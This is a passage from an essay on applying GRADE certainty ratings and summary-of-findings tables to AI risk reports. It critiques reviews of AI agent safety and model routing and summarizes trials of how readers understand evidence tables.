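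The same advice applies to AI risk reports. "All six models scored above 95%, so the test can't show which is more capable" is a better note than "Saturated benchmark" because a reader can check it and knows what kind of test would be more useful.

How much detail to give depends on the table. For a finding about deaths, reviewers might note in the summary-of-findings table only that the confidence interval includes both no effect and appreciable harm. In the evidence profile, Santesso and colleagues would add that the interval includes a 3% absolute reduction in deaths, and that reviewers would need more than 2,000 patients and 250 events to detect an important benefit of that size. A guideline panel may also want references to the individual studies, but these would clutter a table published with the full review.

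*Improving GRADE evidence tables part 2* (Langendam, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues, 2016) surveyed the explanatory notes in 132 randomly chosen Cochrane reviews and 10 medical guidelines. Most notes were informative, but those on imprecision and the source of the baseline risk needed improvement. AI panels are likely to struggle with the same two topics, since many AI evaluations report no uncertainty interval and experts often dispute the baseline.

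### Turning the rating into a sentence

GRADE has standard wording for the plain-language statement in each row. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, set out the current version, shown here for a treatment that reduces an outcome:

| Certainty | Large effect | Moderate effect | Small but important effect | Trivial effect or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | results in a large reduction | reduces | reduces slightly | results in little to no difference |
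| Moderate | probably results in a large reduction | probably reduces | probably reduces slightly | probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | may result in a large reduction | may reduce | may reduce slightly | may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain |

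Authors can also write "likely" for moderate certainty and "the evidence suggests" for low certainty. If the alternative is another active treatment, the sentence should name it. The row about scam targets could read: "Compared with chatbots that refuse, chatbots that write in a bank's name probably increase the number of people who give away bank details." The row about stolen money is one level lower in certainty, so it would use "may" instead of "probably".

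Santesso and colleagues tested the wording in three workshops and a survey of 110 people, mostly experts in review methods. Of the 85 who answered the question, 84 agreed that a statement should combine the size of the effect with the certainty. Respondents agreed less about the words for low certainty. The team had decided in advance to revise any statement that more than 40% of respondents found unacceptable. For low certainty, 50% rejected "appears" and 57% rejected "suggests", yet the team dropped "appears" and kept "suggests", partly because some comments favoured it. An AI panel would do better to use "may", although respondents pointed out that it can also mean "may not". The survey measured whether people who produce reviews find the wording acceptable and did not test whether readers understand it.

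Authors choose the column by the best estimate, not the interval, because the certainty rating already accounts for the interval. Suppose the best estimate is that a treatment improves quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from 1.2 points worse to 4.2 points better, and the smallest important change is 1 point. If certainty is low, the correct statement is that the treatment may improve quality of life, not that it has no effect.

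This rule stops authors from presenting a weak study as evidence of safety, but it can also produce false reassurance. In another example from the same paper, the best estimate is an improvement of 0.3 points, with an interval from 1.8 points worse to 2.3 points better. The standard sentence for this result is that the treatment may have little to no effect, but the data are also consistent with an important harm. This is another reason to print the interval for AI harms.

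Authors judge the size of an effect by the absolute difference in risk, which can hide harms that are unlikely for any one person but affect enormous numbers of people. The chatbot's 5 extra victims per million bulk messages would be trivial by most medical standards, so authors would write that the chatbot probably makes little to no difference. A panel writing for a government should therefore base its cut-offs on the total number of people harmed.

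The standard wording would also improve some existing statements. The *International AI Safety Report* describes early evidence that "shows no effect on overall employment". If a panel rated the certainty of that evidence as low and the best estimate was close to zero, the statement would become "AI may have made little to no difference to overall employment so far". In the survey, 35% to 40% of respondents rejected "does not reduce" for a result close to zero, while 20% rejected "little to no difference".

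### Nine claims about the safety of AI agents

At least two reviews of AI research have published GRADE ratings. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for AI agents, which are language models that plan and carry out tasks. They rated nine claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Grounds for downgrading | Certainty |
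|---|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on broad safety benchmarks | 1 study, 16 agents, 2,000 cases | Imprecision | Moderate |
| Over 90% of translations from English into temporal logic have correct syntax | At least 4 studies | Inconsistency | Moderate |
| 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language have the right meaning | 1 benchmark | Risk of bias, indirectness, imprecision | Very low |
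| Enforcing logical rules as an agent runs gives 100% compliance in closed domains | 2 studies | Same three | Very low |
| Checking a workflow in advance finds structural defects in under a second | 1 study, 18 workflows | Same three | Very low |
| A monitor warns up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms | 1 study, 2 domains | Same three | Very low |
| Blocking unsafe actions lowers the share of tasks that agents complete safely and correctly | 1 study | Same three | Very low |
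| Self-critique improves plans by about 20% | 1 study | Same three | Very low |
| Using Dafny, a language for programs with checkable proofs, gives 86% proof success | 1 study | Same three | Very low |

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order of events, such as "check the customer's identity before opening the account".

Dantas and colleagues wrote down in advance of the table what triggers each downgrade, which makes their ratings much easier to check than unexplained ones. Each trigger takes off one level:

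- Risk of bias, which they call study limitations: the researchers released no code or test materials, tested only one family of models, or reported no variation between runs.
- Inconsistency: independent studies or benchmarks give conflicting results.
- Indirectness: the tests took place in a simulation or a narrow field that differs materially from real use.
- Imprecision: there is only one study, too few tasks, or no confidence interval.

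Some of these triggers don't match their grounds for downgrading. Missing code makes a study hard to check but doesn't bias its result, and a test of only one model family is closer to indirectness. A missing confidence interval can also lower a study's rating by two levels, one for risk of bias and one for imprecision. Dantas and colleagues avoid similar double counting by not taking off a level for unreviewed preprints, because the other grounds already cover the relevant weaknesses.

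The benchmark row shows why the recorded reason matters. The row is downgraded only for imprecision, and the reason given is that there is just one study. This is a mistake by GRADE's standard, because one study can be precise. If the 2,000 cases are a random sample of the situations of interest, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

Indirectness is a better reason to doubt that row. The benchmark dates from 2024, so its 16 agents are poor evidence about those in use now. Dantas and colleagues also warn that most of the studies they reviewed used fixed or sandboxed tasks, unlike agents' open-ended work in practice, but they didn't mark this row down for it. Taking one level off for indirectness instead of imprecision would still leave the rating at moderate, but it would point to a different remedy. A laboratory could reduce the imprecision by adding test cases,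 but to reduce the indirectness it would have to test newer agents on more realistic tasks. The row's claim also needs a date, as do other claims about what models can't do.

The other moderate rating has a similar problem. Three of the four studies cited for it translate English into temporal logic without any AI agent. When three team members repeated part of the screening in September 2026, all of them judged that those papers fell outside the review's criteria. The team kept the papers and disclosed the problem, but didn't lower the rating for indirectness.

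### Starting every claim at high

Dantas and colleagues started all nine claims at high certainty. They argue that a benchmark with fixed tasks and automatic scoring is closer to a controlled observational study than to an uncontrolled case series. But GRADE normally starts observational studies at low certainty, so their argument supports starting the claims at low.

Some of the rows have a better defence for starting at high certainty. The claim that no agent scores above 60% involves no comparison, so a panel could start it at high, as GRADE does for event rates. When researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with and without a safeguard, they control the difference between the two conditions, much as in a trial. A panel could therefore justify starting both kinds of claim at high, but it should do so row by row.

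Dantas and colleagues advise readers who prefer the stricter rule to read every rating one level down. The correct adjustment is two levels, because moderate lies between high and low. All nine ratings would then be very low, including the two that are now moderate.

Dantas and colleagues also left publication bias unscored, because their search couldn't compare published with unpublished results, and described this as a limitation of every rating. Medical raters have the same difficulty but still record whether they suspect such bias. Dantas and colleagues do suspect a bias towards positive results across the literature, and taking off one level for it would have moved the two moderate ratings to low. They didn't record who funded the studies, so readers can't use the review to check whether companies were testing their own products.

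### Eight findings about routing

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviews 2,289 studies of routing, in which an AI system sends each input to only some parts of a model, to one of several models, or to particular agents. It rates certainty as moderate for one finding, low for three and very low for four. The review covers efficiency, not risk, but its ratings raise the same problems as ratings in an AI risk report.

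Mai and colleagues start descriptive findings at high certainty and comparative findings at low certainty. This is more defensible than starting every finding at the same level, because a count of how many studies use a certain design needs no control group, but a comparison between designs is observational, since each research team chose its own method and baseline.

But in the caption to their table, they write that ratings start at high. The starting point matters for their best-supported comparative finding. Among methods that choose between parts of a model, those that blend the parts report better quality more often, and savings in computation less often, than those that select a few. They rate this finding low, and the note lists risk of bias and indirectness. The rating is correct if the finding started at high and lost two levels. If it started at low, the rating would be very low,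 as it would be for every other comparative finding in the table.

Their notes are more informative than the ticks Dantas and colleagues use. For the claim that two kinds of task delegation are growing fastest, they take off two levels for imprecision because there were only two papers on each in the earlier period. Their note for the moderate rating is much less useful. They mention that they checked their data twice, which is a reason for confidence, and then take off one level for indirectness without explaining what was indirect.

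### What both tables lack

Neither table would pass as a GRADE summary-of-findings table:

| Part of a GRADE row | Dantas and colleagues | Mai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two conditions to compare | In two of nine claims | In three of eight findings |
| Relative effect | At most one, "about 20%" | None in the table |
| Absolute effect | None | None |
| Amount of evidence | Number of studies, sometimes with test cases | Number of papers in most rows |
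| Reasons for the rating | Ticks, with written triggers | A note in every row |

In the study behind the claim about blocking unsafe actions, the safeguard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The row doesn't include the result for the same agents without the safeguard, so readers can't tell whether blocking lowered that share. The row on self-critique does involve a comparison, but "about 20%" could mean a relative rise, such as from 50% to 60%, or a rise of 20 percentage points, such as from 50% to 70%.

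One result that Dantas and colleagues report outside their table would make a better row. In a study of household agents, a monitor reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%, a risk ratio of about 0.35. A reader would still need the baseline to calculate how many unsafe actions the monitor prevents.

Mai and colleagues have enough data to fill in some of the missing columns, but the numbers would describe papers instead of systems. Among papers that reported on quality, 92% of those on blending claimed an improvement, compared with 79% of those on the standard method of selecting a few parts, or 13 more papers per 100. These percentages don't show how much quality improved, because they count a small gain the same as a large one. The odds ratio in the text is 2.9, which sounds far more impressive than 92% against 79% because claims of improvement are common in both groups.

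### When nearly every rating is low

A reader could reasonably object that a column of "very low" ratings is useless. It doesn't help anyone choose between the rows, and people may learn to ignore it. For comparison, researchers have counted how often each rating appears in medical reviews.

*High quality of the evidence for medical and other health-related interventions* (Fleming, Koletsi and Ioannidis, 2016) examined the first main outcome in 608 Cochrane reviews with GRADE ratings. *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* (Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,567 treatments that reviewers had compared with placebo, usual care or no treatment. *The Quality of the Evidence According to GRADE Is Predominantly Low* (Pandis, Fleming and colleagues, 2015) rated the evidence in oral health.

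| What the ratings cover | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First main outcome, 608 reviews (Fleming and colleagues) | 13.5% | 30.8% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Best-rated outcome, 1,567 treatments (Howick and colleagues) | 12.1% | 30.1% | 34.0% | 23.8% |
| Oral health (Pandis and colleagues) | 2% | 18% | 80% with very low | (see low) |
| AI agent safety (Dantas and colleagues) | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
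| AI routing (Mai and colleagues) | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

High certainty is uncommon even in medicine, so its absence from an AI table is no reason to reject the format. Medical evidence is also weaker for harms than for benefits, which matters here because most rows in an AI risk report are about harms. Howick and colleagues found that reviewers had quantified harms for only 577 of the 1,567 treatments, and that high-quality evidence supported just 33 of those 577 results.

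Still, medical ratings vary more than the AI ratings do. In the first two rows, more than 40% are moderate or high, so a doctor can use them to tell firm evidence from weak. The seven very low ratings in the agent review don't distinguish between the claims, because each claim lost a level on the same three grounds.

More research won't necessarily solve this, because new studies with the same flaws as the old ones make an estimate more precise but no less biased. Medical Xpress (2020) describes a study of 154 Cochrane reviews that updated some of the 608 with newer evidence. The updates did not have better ratings. According to AusDoc's *Just 1 out of 10 treatments backed by high-quality evidence*, about 10% had high-quality evidence for the first main outcome, compared with 13.5% in the earlier set, though in a sample of that size the fall could easily be due to chance.

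An AI risk panel could make low ratings more useful by rating broader claims. Dantas and colleagues define certainty as how close a reported figure is likely to be to the true one, and many of their claims contain exact figures. Nobody should be confident that between 24.8% and 34.2% of translations into a planning language have the right meaning, since that range comes from one benchmark. The claim that most translations get the meaning wrong would still hold if those figures were far off, so it might deserve a higher rating from the same data. The panel would have to choose the broader claim before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could keep loosening the wording until the rating was high enough.

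For very low certainty evidence, GRADE's standard wording also lets authors either write only that the evidence is very uncertain or add a direction of effect, as in "may reduce unsafe actions but the evidence is very uncertain". Santesso and colleagues suggest adding the direction when the evidence is close to a low rating.

A very low rating is still worth printing. Without it, a minister might quote the 15.84 seconds of warning as though every agent had such a monitor. The rating and its note would show that the figure comes from one study in two domains.

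### Do raters agree?

*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013) tested whether different people reach the same ratings. After two training exercises, participants each rated 16 outcomes alone, first by overall impression and then by following GRADE. Randomly chosen pairs then agreed on a joint rating. People agreed more when they used GRADE than when they relied on impressions, and the researchers concluded that two trained people working separately can rate evidence reliably. Agreeing on ratings in pairs did not improve reliability.

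For an AI panel, this supports having two people rate every row separately before they discuss their ratings. But the participants had training and were rating medical evidence, for which GRADE has detailed guidance. People rating AI evidence would have to decide for themselves whether a simulated office is a serious or very serious form of indirectness, and two careful raters could easily disagree.

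The routing review's pilot is the closest thing to a test on AI research, although it covers only risk of bias. Across 48 papers, two assessments agreed on the overall judgment 77% of the time. Mai and colleagues attribute the results to automated evaluations in one place and to independent reviewers in another, so it isn't clear whether they measure agreement between people.

Written reasons make such disagreements less of a problem for readers who study the notes, but those who read only the certainty column see just the rating the panel happened to choose.

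### Do ratings predict later results?

Raters can agree and still be wrong. If their certainty ratings are valid, estimates with high ratings should change less than estimates with low ones when better evidence arrives. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2015) tested this for the version of GRADE that US Evidence-based Practice Centers use when they review medical research for the government. The study used Cochrane reports on outcomes with high-quality evidence.

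Gartlehner and colleagues used the C-index to measure how well the ratings predicted whether estimates would stay stable. The C-index is roughly the chance that an estimate that stayed stable had a higher rating than one that changed. Perfect ratings would score 1 and random ratings 0.5. They found values between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on how they defined stability. The confidence intervals ran from 0.47 to 0.66 and from 0.50 to 0.67, so the ratings may have been no better than chance. They also concluded that many ratings of low or "insufficient", a level in the US version, appeared to be too strict.

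This is a serious weakness in the case for certainty ratings. It counts against treating "low" as a forecast that a result will change, and against dismissing a claim about AI harm because of its rating alone. The recorded reasons are still useful, because a reader can learn from them that an experiment used mock bank details or that a benchmark tested old models.

Nobody knows whether ratings of AI evidence would predict later results any better. AI researchers could find out sooner than medical researchers, because they can often repeat a benchmark within weeks, while a drug trial may take years. A panel could publish dated ratings, decide in advance how large a change would count as a different result, and compare the ratings with new studies a year later. It would have to repeat the tests on the original models as well as on newer ones to tell whether an estimate had been wrong or the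 technology had changed.

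## What trials and user tests show about readers

Tests of GRADE tables with doctors, researchers and guideline panels have had mixed results. In some trials, a better layout more than doubled the share of correct answers to certain questions. In another trial, people given the tables did no better than people given only the full review, and possibly worse. There is very little evidence on whether the tables change decisions.

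### Satisfied readers with wrong answers

Cochrane's version of the summary-of-findings table went through several drafts. Rosenbaum, Glenton and colleagues (2010), in *User Testing and Stakeholder Feedback*, collected comments from an advisory group of more than 50 people. They also asked 21 health professionals and researchers in Norway and the UK to think aloud as they used the drafts. The main problem was that readers didn't know what the different numbers referred to. The team spent much of its effort reconciling the advisers' wish for precise data with the readers' need for a simple table.

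Rosenbaum's 2010 doctoral thesis on this work, *Improving the User Experience of Evidence*, describes other obstacles. Jargon and abbreviations frustrated people, especially those reading in a second language. Results on an unfamiliar scale were often hard to understand. Some health professionals and policymakers did not know what a systematic review was or confused it with a single trial.

*Summary of Findings tables in Cochrane reviews improved understanding and rapid retrieval* (Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman, 2010) reports two small randomised trials, both using a Cochrane review on compression stockings and blood clots. In the first, 72 people at a workshop for newcomers to evidence-based practice received the review, 47 with a table and 25 without. Of those with the table, 68% agreed that the results for important outcomes were easy to find, compared with 40% of those without. Of all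 72, 81% wanted such tables in Cochrane reviews.

But when the researchers asked people in a discussion afterwards to work out the risk of a clot with stockings, many got it wrong. The table gave the effect only as a difference, "9 fewer per 1,000". If 10 in 1,000 people get a clot without stockings, "9 fewer" means that 1 in 1,000 gets one with them, but a hurried reader could take 9 per 1,000 to be the risk itself. Rosenbaum and colleagues concluded that satisfaction alone can be a misleading measure of success.

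### The second trial

The second trial tested how well 33 staff members of Cochrane groups in continental Europe understood a table that showed the risk with stockings in place of the difference column. Of those given the review alone, 44% correctly gave the risk without stockings, compared with 93% of those who also had the table. For the risk with stockings, the shares were 11% and 87%. Readers took an average of 4 minutes to find the risk without stockings using the review alone, and 90 seconds with the table.

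The abstract says that 18 people had the table and 15 did not, but the text says that 15 had it and 18 did not. Only the group sizes in the text fit the reported percentages, since 14 of 15 is 93% and 8 of 18 is 44%.

On those figures, only 2 of the 18 people without a table could give the risk with stockings, although all of them worked for Cochrane and had the whole review. This is the best evidence that readers may not take in a number even when the report contains it.

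The size of the improvement is much less certain. Rosenbaum and colleagues calculated that they needed 58 people per group, but they stopped at 33 in total, partly because the effect looked so large. Stopping a trial early because the results look good tends to exaggerate the effect. Even without accounting for early stopping, a 95% confidence interval for the rise from 44% to 93% runs from about 17 to 70 percentage points.

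The table also helped less with other questions, according to the full results in *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* (Sharp, Baki and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on summaries for guideline panels. Asked how confident the summarized review's authors were, 87% of people with the table answered correctly, compared with 67% without it. Asked which outcomes were important, 53% answered correctly with the table and 33% without it. Both differences could be due to chance, and the table saved no time on either question.

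### Printing the numbers that readers need

The largest trial of the tables tested a new layout against the one that Cochrane was then using. Carrasco-Labra, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues (2016), in *Improving GRADE evidence tables part 1*, randomly assigned 290 clinicians, guideline developers and researchers to one of two tables about probiotics for children taking antibiotics. The new one is the table in Cochrane's handbook that has a sentence for each row. Participants answered seven multiple-choice questions online:

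| Question | Correct with new table | Correct with old table |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the evidence on adverse events rated low? | 89% | 82% |
| Do fewer children under five get diarrhoea with probiotics? | 96% | 96% |
| How many fewer children under five get it? | 98% | 35% |
| Which statement best describes the result for adverse events? | 88% | 26% |
| Which result for children under five is most certain? | 97% | 90% |
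| How many participants and studies are behind the adverse-events result? | 95% | 98% |
| How many fewer or more children over five get diarrhoea? | 94% | 88% |

Only two of the gaps are large. The first concerns the difference between the two risks, which the new table showed. Readers of the old table had to subtract 89 per 1,000 from 223 per 1,000 themselves.

But subtraction can't be the whole explanation, because readers of the old table also had to subtract to answer the question about older children, and 88% of them got it right. Something else, perhaps the wording of the answer options, probably made the question about younger children harder. Adding a difference column to another table may therefore help much less than the rise from 35% to 98% suggests.

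The other large gap was in understanding the size of the effect and its certainty together. The new table stated in one cell that there "may be little or no difference in adverse events", so if the correct option used similar words, readers only had to match the two. The result for the old table is still worrying. About half of these readers had a master's degree or doctorate in research methods or epidemiology, but only about a quarter could turn the old table's risks of 18 and 23 per 1,000 and low certainty rating into the right statement.

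Carrasco-Labra and colleagues changed several features of the table at once, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Most of the researchers belonged to the GRADE Working Group or Cochrane, which gave them a stake in the tables. The groups were also unequal, with 122 people receiving the new table and 168 the old one. If the software gave each person an equal chance of either table, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. These weaknesses probably don't account for gaps of more than 60 points, but they are a reason not to rely on the smaller ones.

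In both 2010 and 2016, readers struggled with the number they had to calculate. In the 2010 workshop, they had the difference ("9 fewer per 1,000") and struggled to work out the risk with stockings. In 2016, readers of the old table had both risks and struggled to work out the difference. This would explain why the difference column succeeded even though the earlier readers found a difference confusing. A table that prints both risks and the difference avoids both problems.

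A 2023 trial by Morgan, Yepes-Nuñez and colleagues, *Improving grading of recommendations assessment, development, and evaluation evidence tables part 4*, supports printing these numbers. It compared the current GRADE table, an alternative GRADE table and one adapted from the US Evidence-based Practice Centers. The readers included policymakers as well as researchers, guideline developers and health care providers. Fewer than 35% of people with the adapted US table correctly answered questions about the size of the risk and the risk difference, compared with more than 85% with either GRADE table. Understanding of certainty and treatment effect was similar in all three groups. Only 129 of the 179 people who entered the trial finished it, so the exact percentages are doubtful.

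### Percentages, frequencies and footnotes

The new layout in the 2016 trial is also flawed, because it describes the benefit for young children as "13.4% fewer children". A reader could mistake that for the relative reduction, which is 60%. "13 fewer in every 100 children" would be harder to misread.

It is unclear whether readers generally understand percentages better than frequencies such as "22 in 100". Carrasco-Labra and colleagues cite a large trial by Woloshin and Schwartz in which US adults understood percentages better, and a systematic review whose findings favored frequencies. Frequencies are more practical for rare AI harms. In the invented example of bulk scam messages, risks of 10 and 15 per million would become 0.001% and 0.0015%, which few people could compare at a glance.

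Whichever format a panel chooses, it should keep essential information out of the footnotes. Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2018), in *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?*, describe a 2012 trial by Vandvik and colleagues with 88 members and editors of a guideline panel on blood clots. The trial compared an evidence profile that had details such as the time period for each risk in its cells with one that had them in footnotes. When asked about the time period, 58% of people with the first version answered correctly, compared with 11% of those with the second.

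Both versions gave the separate risks, but only the first also gave the difference in risk. Of the people with the first version, 95% could identify the range in which the effect might lie, compared with 54% of those with the second. The two groups did about equally well on the remaining questions.

The finding on footnotes matters for AI tables because results depend heavily on which model the researchers tested and when. If experts on blood clots overlooked a footnote about the time period, a minister's adviser is likely to overlook a note that the result is for a model two years out of date.

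### The trial in Kenya

*Comparison of Alternative Evidence Summary and Presentation Formats in Clinical Guideline Development* (Opiyo, Shepperd and colleagues, 2013) is the least encouraging trial and in some ways the most realistic. It tested three formats on a panel that was about to write national guidelines on newborn care. The topics were feeding sick babies, hand hygiene, and kangaroo care for low-birth-weight babies. Each member received the evidence on one topic as a systematic review alone, on another as a review with summary-of-findings tables, and on the third as a layered summary. The layered summary included the tables and began with a short statement of the main findings, followed by a narrative report that discussed local conditions, and then the full review.

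Members received the material a month before the workshop and had it with them during the test. The 65 who completed it gave these results:

| | Review alone | Review with tables | Layered summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 91 of 130 (70.0%) | 79 of 130 (60.8%) | 80 of 129 (62.0%) |
| Odds ratio for a correct answer, compared with the review alone (95% CI) | | 0.59 (0.32 to 1.07) | 0.66 (0.36 to 1.21) |
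| Clarity and accessibility score, compared with the review alone (95% CI) | | 0.11 lower (0.71 lower to 0.48 higher) | 0.52 higher (0.06 to 0.99 higher) |

The differences in correct answers were not statistically significant, but the tables could still have made readers less accurate. If 70% of answers are correct with the review alone, the confidence interval for the tables runs from about 27 percentage points worse to 1 point better. Opiyo and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 40 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one in either direction.

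Tables helped Cochrane's staff but not the Kenyan panel, possibly because the panel's members had less practice with this kind of evidence. Nearly a third had never read a systematic review, and only a quarter could calculate a risk ratio. They also had to read material on three topics, and some had not opened it. The results may also differ because Cochrane's staff had to find specific numbers printed in the table, whereas the Kenyan questions tested whether people understood what each treatment did for newborns.

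Of the 16 members interviewed, some found the tables good for "rapid consultation", but others could not follow them alone. One had trouble telling the grades of evidence apart and needed to go back to the written summaries. Another said the tables gave no sense of how the researchers had reached their conclusions. Most preferred the short narrative reports.

The paper gives conflicting results on how easy the tables were to read. According to the text, 51% of the panel found systematic reviews easier to read than the tables, but the paper's table of responses shows that 51% found the reviews more difficult and 26% found them easier. The response table is more reliable because it gives the counts (31 and 16 of 61 people) and the wording of the question. It also fits the panel's stated preferences, since 40% strongly preferred the tables and 32% the reviews.

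Petkovic and colleagues repeat the text's version. They also misread the odds ratios of 0.59 and 0.66 as better odds of a correct answer with a summary, when ratios below 1 mean worse odds. This weakens their conclusion that summaries may be easier to understand than full reviews.

### What readers like

In Kenya, more people preferred the tables than preferred the reviews, but they did not answer more questions correctly with the tables. Sharp and colleagues describe a similar result from a trial by Buljan and colleagues. The trial gave 99 patient representatives a research summary as either an infographic or plain text. The infographic scored 33 out of 50 for reading experience and the text 22.5, but both groups had a median knowledge score of 7 out of 10. Among 64 doctors, the infographic also scored higher for reading experience but did not improve knowledge.

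Preferences are still useful for deciding what people will bother to read. For *Co-design workshops to develop evidence synthesis summary formats*, Murray, Magendran and colleagues (2024) held six online focus groups with 30 people, mostly researchers, who had worked on evidence reviews or clinical guidelines. Most wanted a one-page summary with links to the full report and little on methods or statistics. Some considered summary-of-findings tables very important for guideline groups, but participants warned that a long one is "overwhelming". With many outcomes and time points, the reader can't tell which matters most. One suggestion was to break the table into categories.

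The groups disagreed about how much to explain. Some thought certainty ratings helped readers trust the evidence, while one participant thought a summary shouldn't explain the scale at all. In the 2016 trial, 72% of people wanted the definitions of the ratings in the table, even though the new layout they preferred overall had removed them. One solution is to print one line under the table defining only the ratings it uses.

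A participant in the focus groups also warned that people can take "very low certainty" to mean that a treatment doesn't work. Readers of an AI risk report who made the same mistake would take "we know very little about this harm" to mean "this harm is unlikely". Murray and colleagues did not measure how often people make this mistake, so a panel would have to test its own wording.

Sharp and colleagues drew 126 recommendations from their review, but only nine had support from both trials and interviews. These include keeping the summary short and structured, using summary-of-findings tables, defining statistical terms and explaining how the authors judged the quality of the evidence. Some of the others conflict because readers asked for different things. For example, clinicians wanted the usual order of a scientific abstract, while policymakers wanted to avoid academic formatting.

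### Whether summaries change decisions

Readers can understand a table and still ignore it when making a decision. Petkovic and colleagues looked for trials that measured whether summaries affected decisions and found two, neither of which tested a GRADE table.

Dobbins and colleagues studied 108 Canadian public health departments that were planning programmes on children's weight. Some had access to an online library of reviews, some also received targeted emails with links to summaries, and the rest had the library, the emails and an adviser who helped them use research. None of these approaches had a significant effect on how far departments said they considered research in a recent decision. The email group adopted more policies and programmes backed by evidence, with an average rise of 1.67 (95% CI 0.37 to 2.97). But the group that also had an adviser showed no such rise, which makes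 it hard to attribute the email group's rise to the summaries.

In the other trial, Brownson and colleagues sent policy briefs on breast cancer screening to US state legislators, their staff and senior officials, 291 of whom took part. Each received one of four versions, which focused on either data or a personal story and used either state or local figures. Among those who received state figures, legislators rated their likelihood of using the brief at 4.1 out of 5 for the data version and 3.1 for the story. Staff rated the story higher, at 3.4 compared with 2.5 for the data version. Only about a third of those invited responded, and the ratings measure expected rather than actual use.

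In a third trial in the review, which measured beliefs, Masset and colleagues sent a policy brief to 807 people who normally read about international development. The brief raised the share who had an opinion about the strength of the evidence by 20 to 25 percentage points, but did little to change existing opinions. Half the participants dropped out before the first follow-up.

In the closest test of GRADE itself, cited by Opiyo and colleagues, García and colleagues showed 216 paediatricians and trainees in Mexico the same clinical recommendation under four grading systems. GRADE had the most influence on whether they would use the treatment, which is an improvement only if it leads to better decisions. The decision was hypothetical, and the researchers found no significant difference in clarity between the systems.

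South, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of interventions to disseminate the results*, reviewed studies up to April 2022 and found no consistent benefit from summary formats. None of the five studies of such formats measured a change in policy or practice. The review's conclusion about understanding is probably too negative. The five studies don't include the trial by Carrasco-Labra and colleagues, and one result counted as a harm favours summary-of-findings tables, because students liked a fishbone diagram less than the table.

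South and colleagues found better evidence for face-to-face meetings. When trained educators met with doctors and other health professionals, practice usually improved, and two trials reported small benefits for patients' health. The only study of policy found no improvement. Even so, a panel that wants officials to act on its table should probably plan to brief them in person.

### Ministers, legislators and journalists

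None of these studies tested a GRADE table about AI. One trial included legislators, but it used ordinary policy briefs, and Sharp and colleagues excluded studies of journalists. Any conclusion about how legislators or journalists would read these tables has to come from studies of people with different training, available time and prior knowledge.

The large gains in 2010 and 2016 came from people who read medical evidence for a living or consult it regularly. Most ministers and journalists have less statistical training, so the Kenyan panel is probably a better guide to how they would do. But that panel had an advantage too, because its members were mostly doctors and nurses reading about newborn care. A minister reading about AI may not know what a benchmark is, and would have to learn the subject and the format at the same time.

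Some findings should still carry over to AI risk reports. People with more training than most ministers failed to subtract two numbers or overlooked a footnote, and there is no reason to expect ministers to do better. It therefore makes sense to print the difference between the numbers and put essential details in the table cells. Both changes take little effort, though nobody knows how much they would help.

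The sentence in each row is likely to matter most to journalists because they can quote it. Carrasco-Labra and colleagues cite a trial of summaries for the public in which 53% of people understood the results when the sentences included numbers and described both the effect and the quality of the evidence, compared with 18% when the statements were only qualitative. A sentence such as "chatbots probably increase fraud" should therefore include the numbers, so that anyone who copies it into an article copies them too.

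AI tables will also contain features that the medical trials barely tested. The probiotics table had five results, all backed by studies and rated moderate or low certainty. An AI table may have several rows rated very low, an empty row for the worst outcome, and benchmark scores in place of data on real harm. Readers who understand a drop from 22.3% to 8.9% may still misunderstand the dash that marks an empty row.

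Here is how the invented row on bank messages might look if a panel followed these lessons:

| Outcome and evidence | Chatbot refuses | Chatbot writes the message | Difference (95% CI) | Risk ratio (95% CI) | Certainty | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank details given away by people who have already replied to a scammer (4 experiments, 2,140 people, models from early 2026) | 100 per 1,000 | 150 per 1,000 | 50 more per 1,000 (20 to 90 more) | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.9) | Moderate, because every experiment used mock bank details | Chatbots that write in a bank's name probably increase the number of people who give away bank details, by about 50 in every 1,000 |

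The reader does not have to calculate anything from the row, and the only reason for downgrading is next to the rating. But the row is crowded. A panel could drop the risk ratio from the version for ministers, since the two risks and their difference already give the size of the effect, and keep it in the full table.

### Testing an AI table before publication

A panel could test such a table using the medical researchers' methods. It could start with think-aloud tests on about 20 legislative aides, officials and journalists. These would be cheap and would probably reveal the worst misunderstandings. If the table still seemed usable, the panel could run a trial in which half the readers get the table and half get the usual executive summary. Rosenbaum and colleagues calculated that 58 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 75% in correct answers.

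The questions should cover the places where an AI table is most likely to mislead:

- How many people in 1,000 give away their details when the chatbot writes the message, and how many more is that than when it refuses?
- Which outcomes has nobody studied?
- Does "very low certainty" mean that the harm is unlikely?
- Which models did the researchers test, and when?
- Does a higher benchmark score show that more people have come to harm?

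The panel could also ask journalists to write a one-sentence news summary and count how many of the summaries keep the word "probably". It could ask officials to choose between two policies and see whether the table changes their choice, though a hypothetical choice is only a surrogate for a real one.

Recruiting policymakers for a trial would be difficult. Petkovic and colleagues mention one such trial that its organisers abandoned after recruiting 15% of the people they needed. An AI panel has an advantage because the governments that commission its report could ask their own staff to take part.

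## A worked table on persuasion by AI systems

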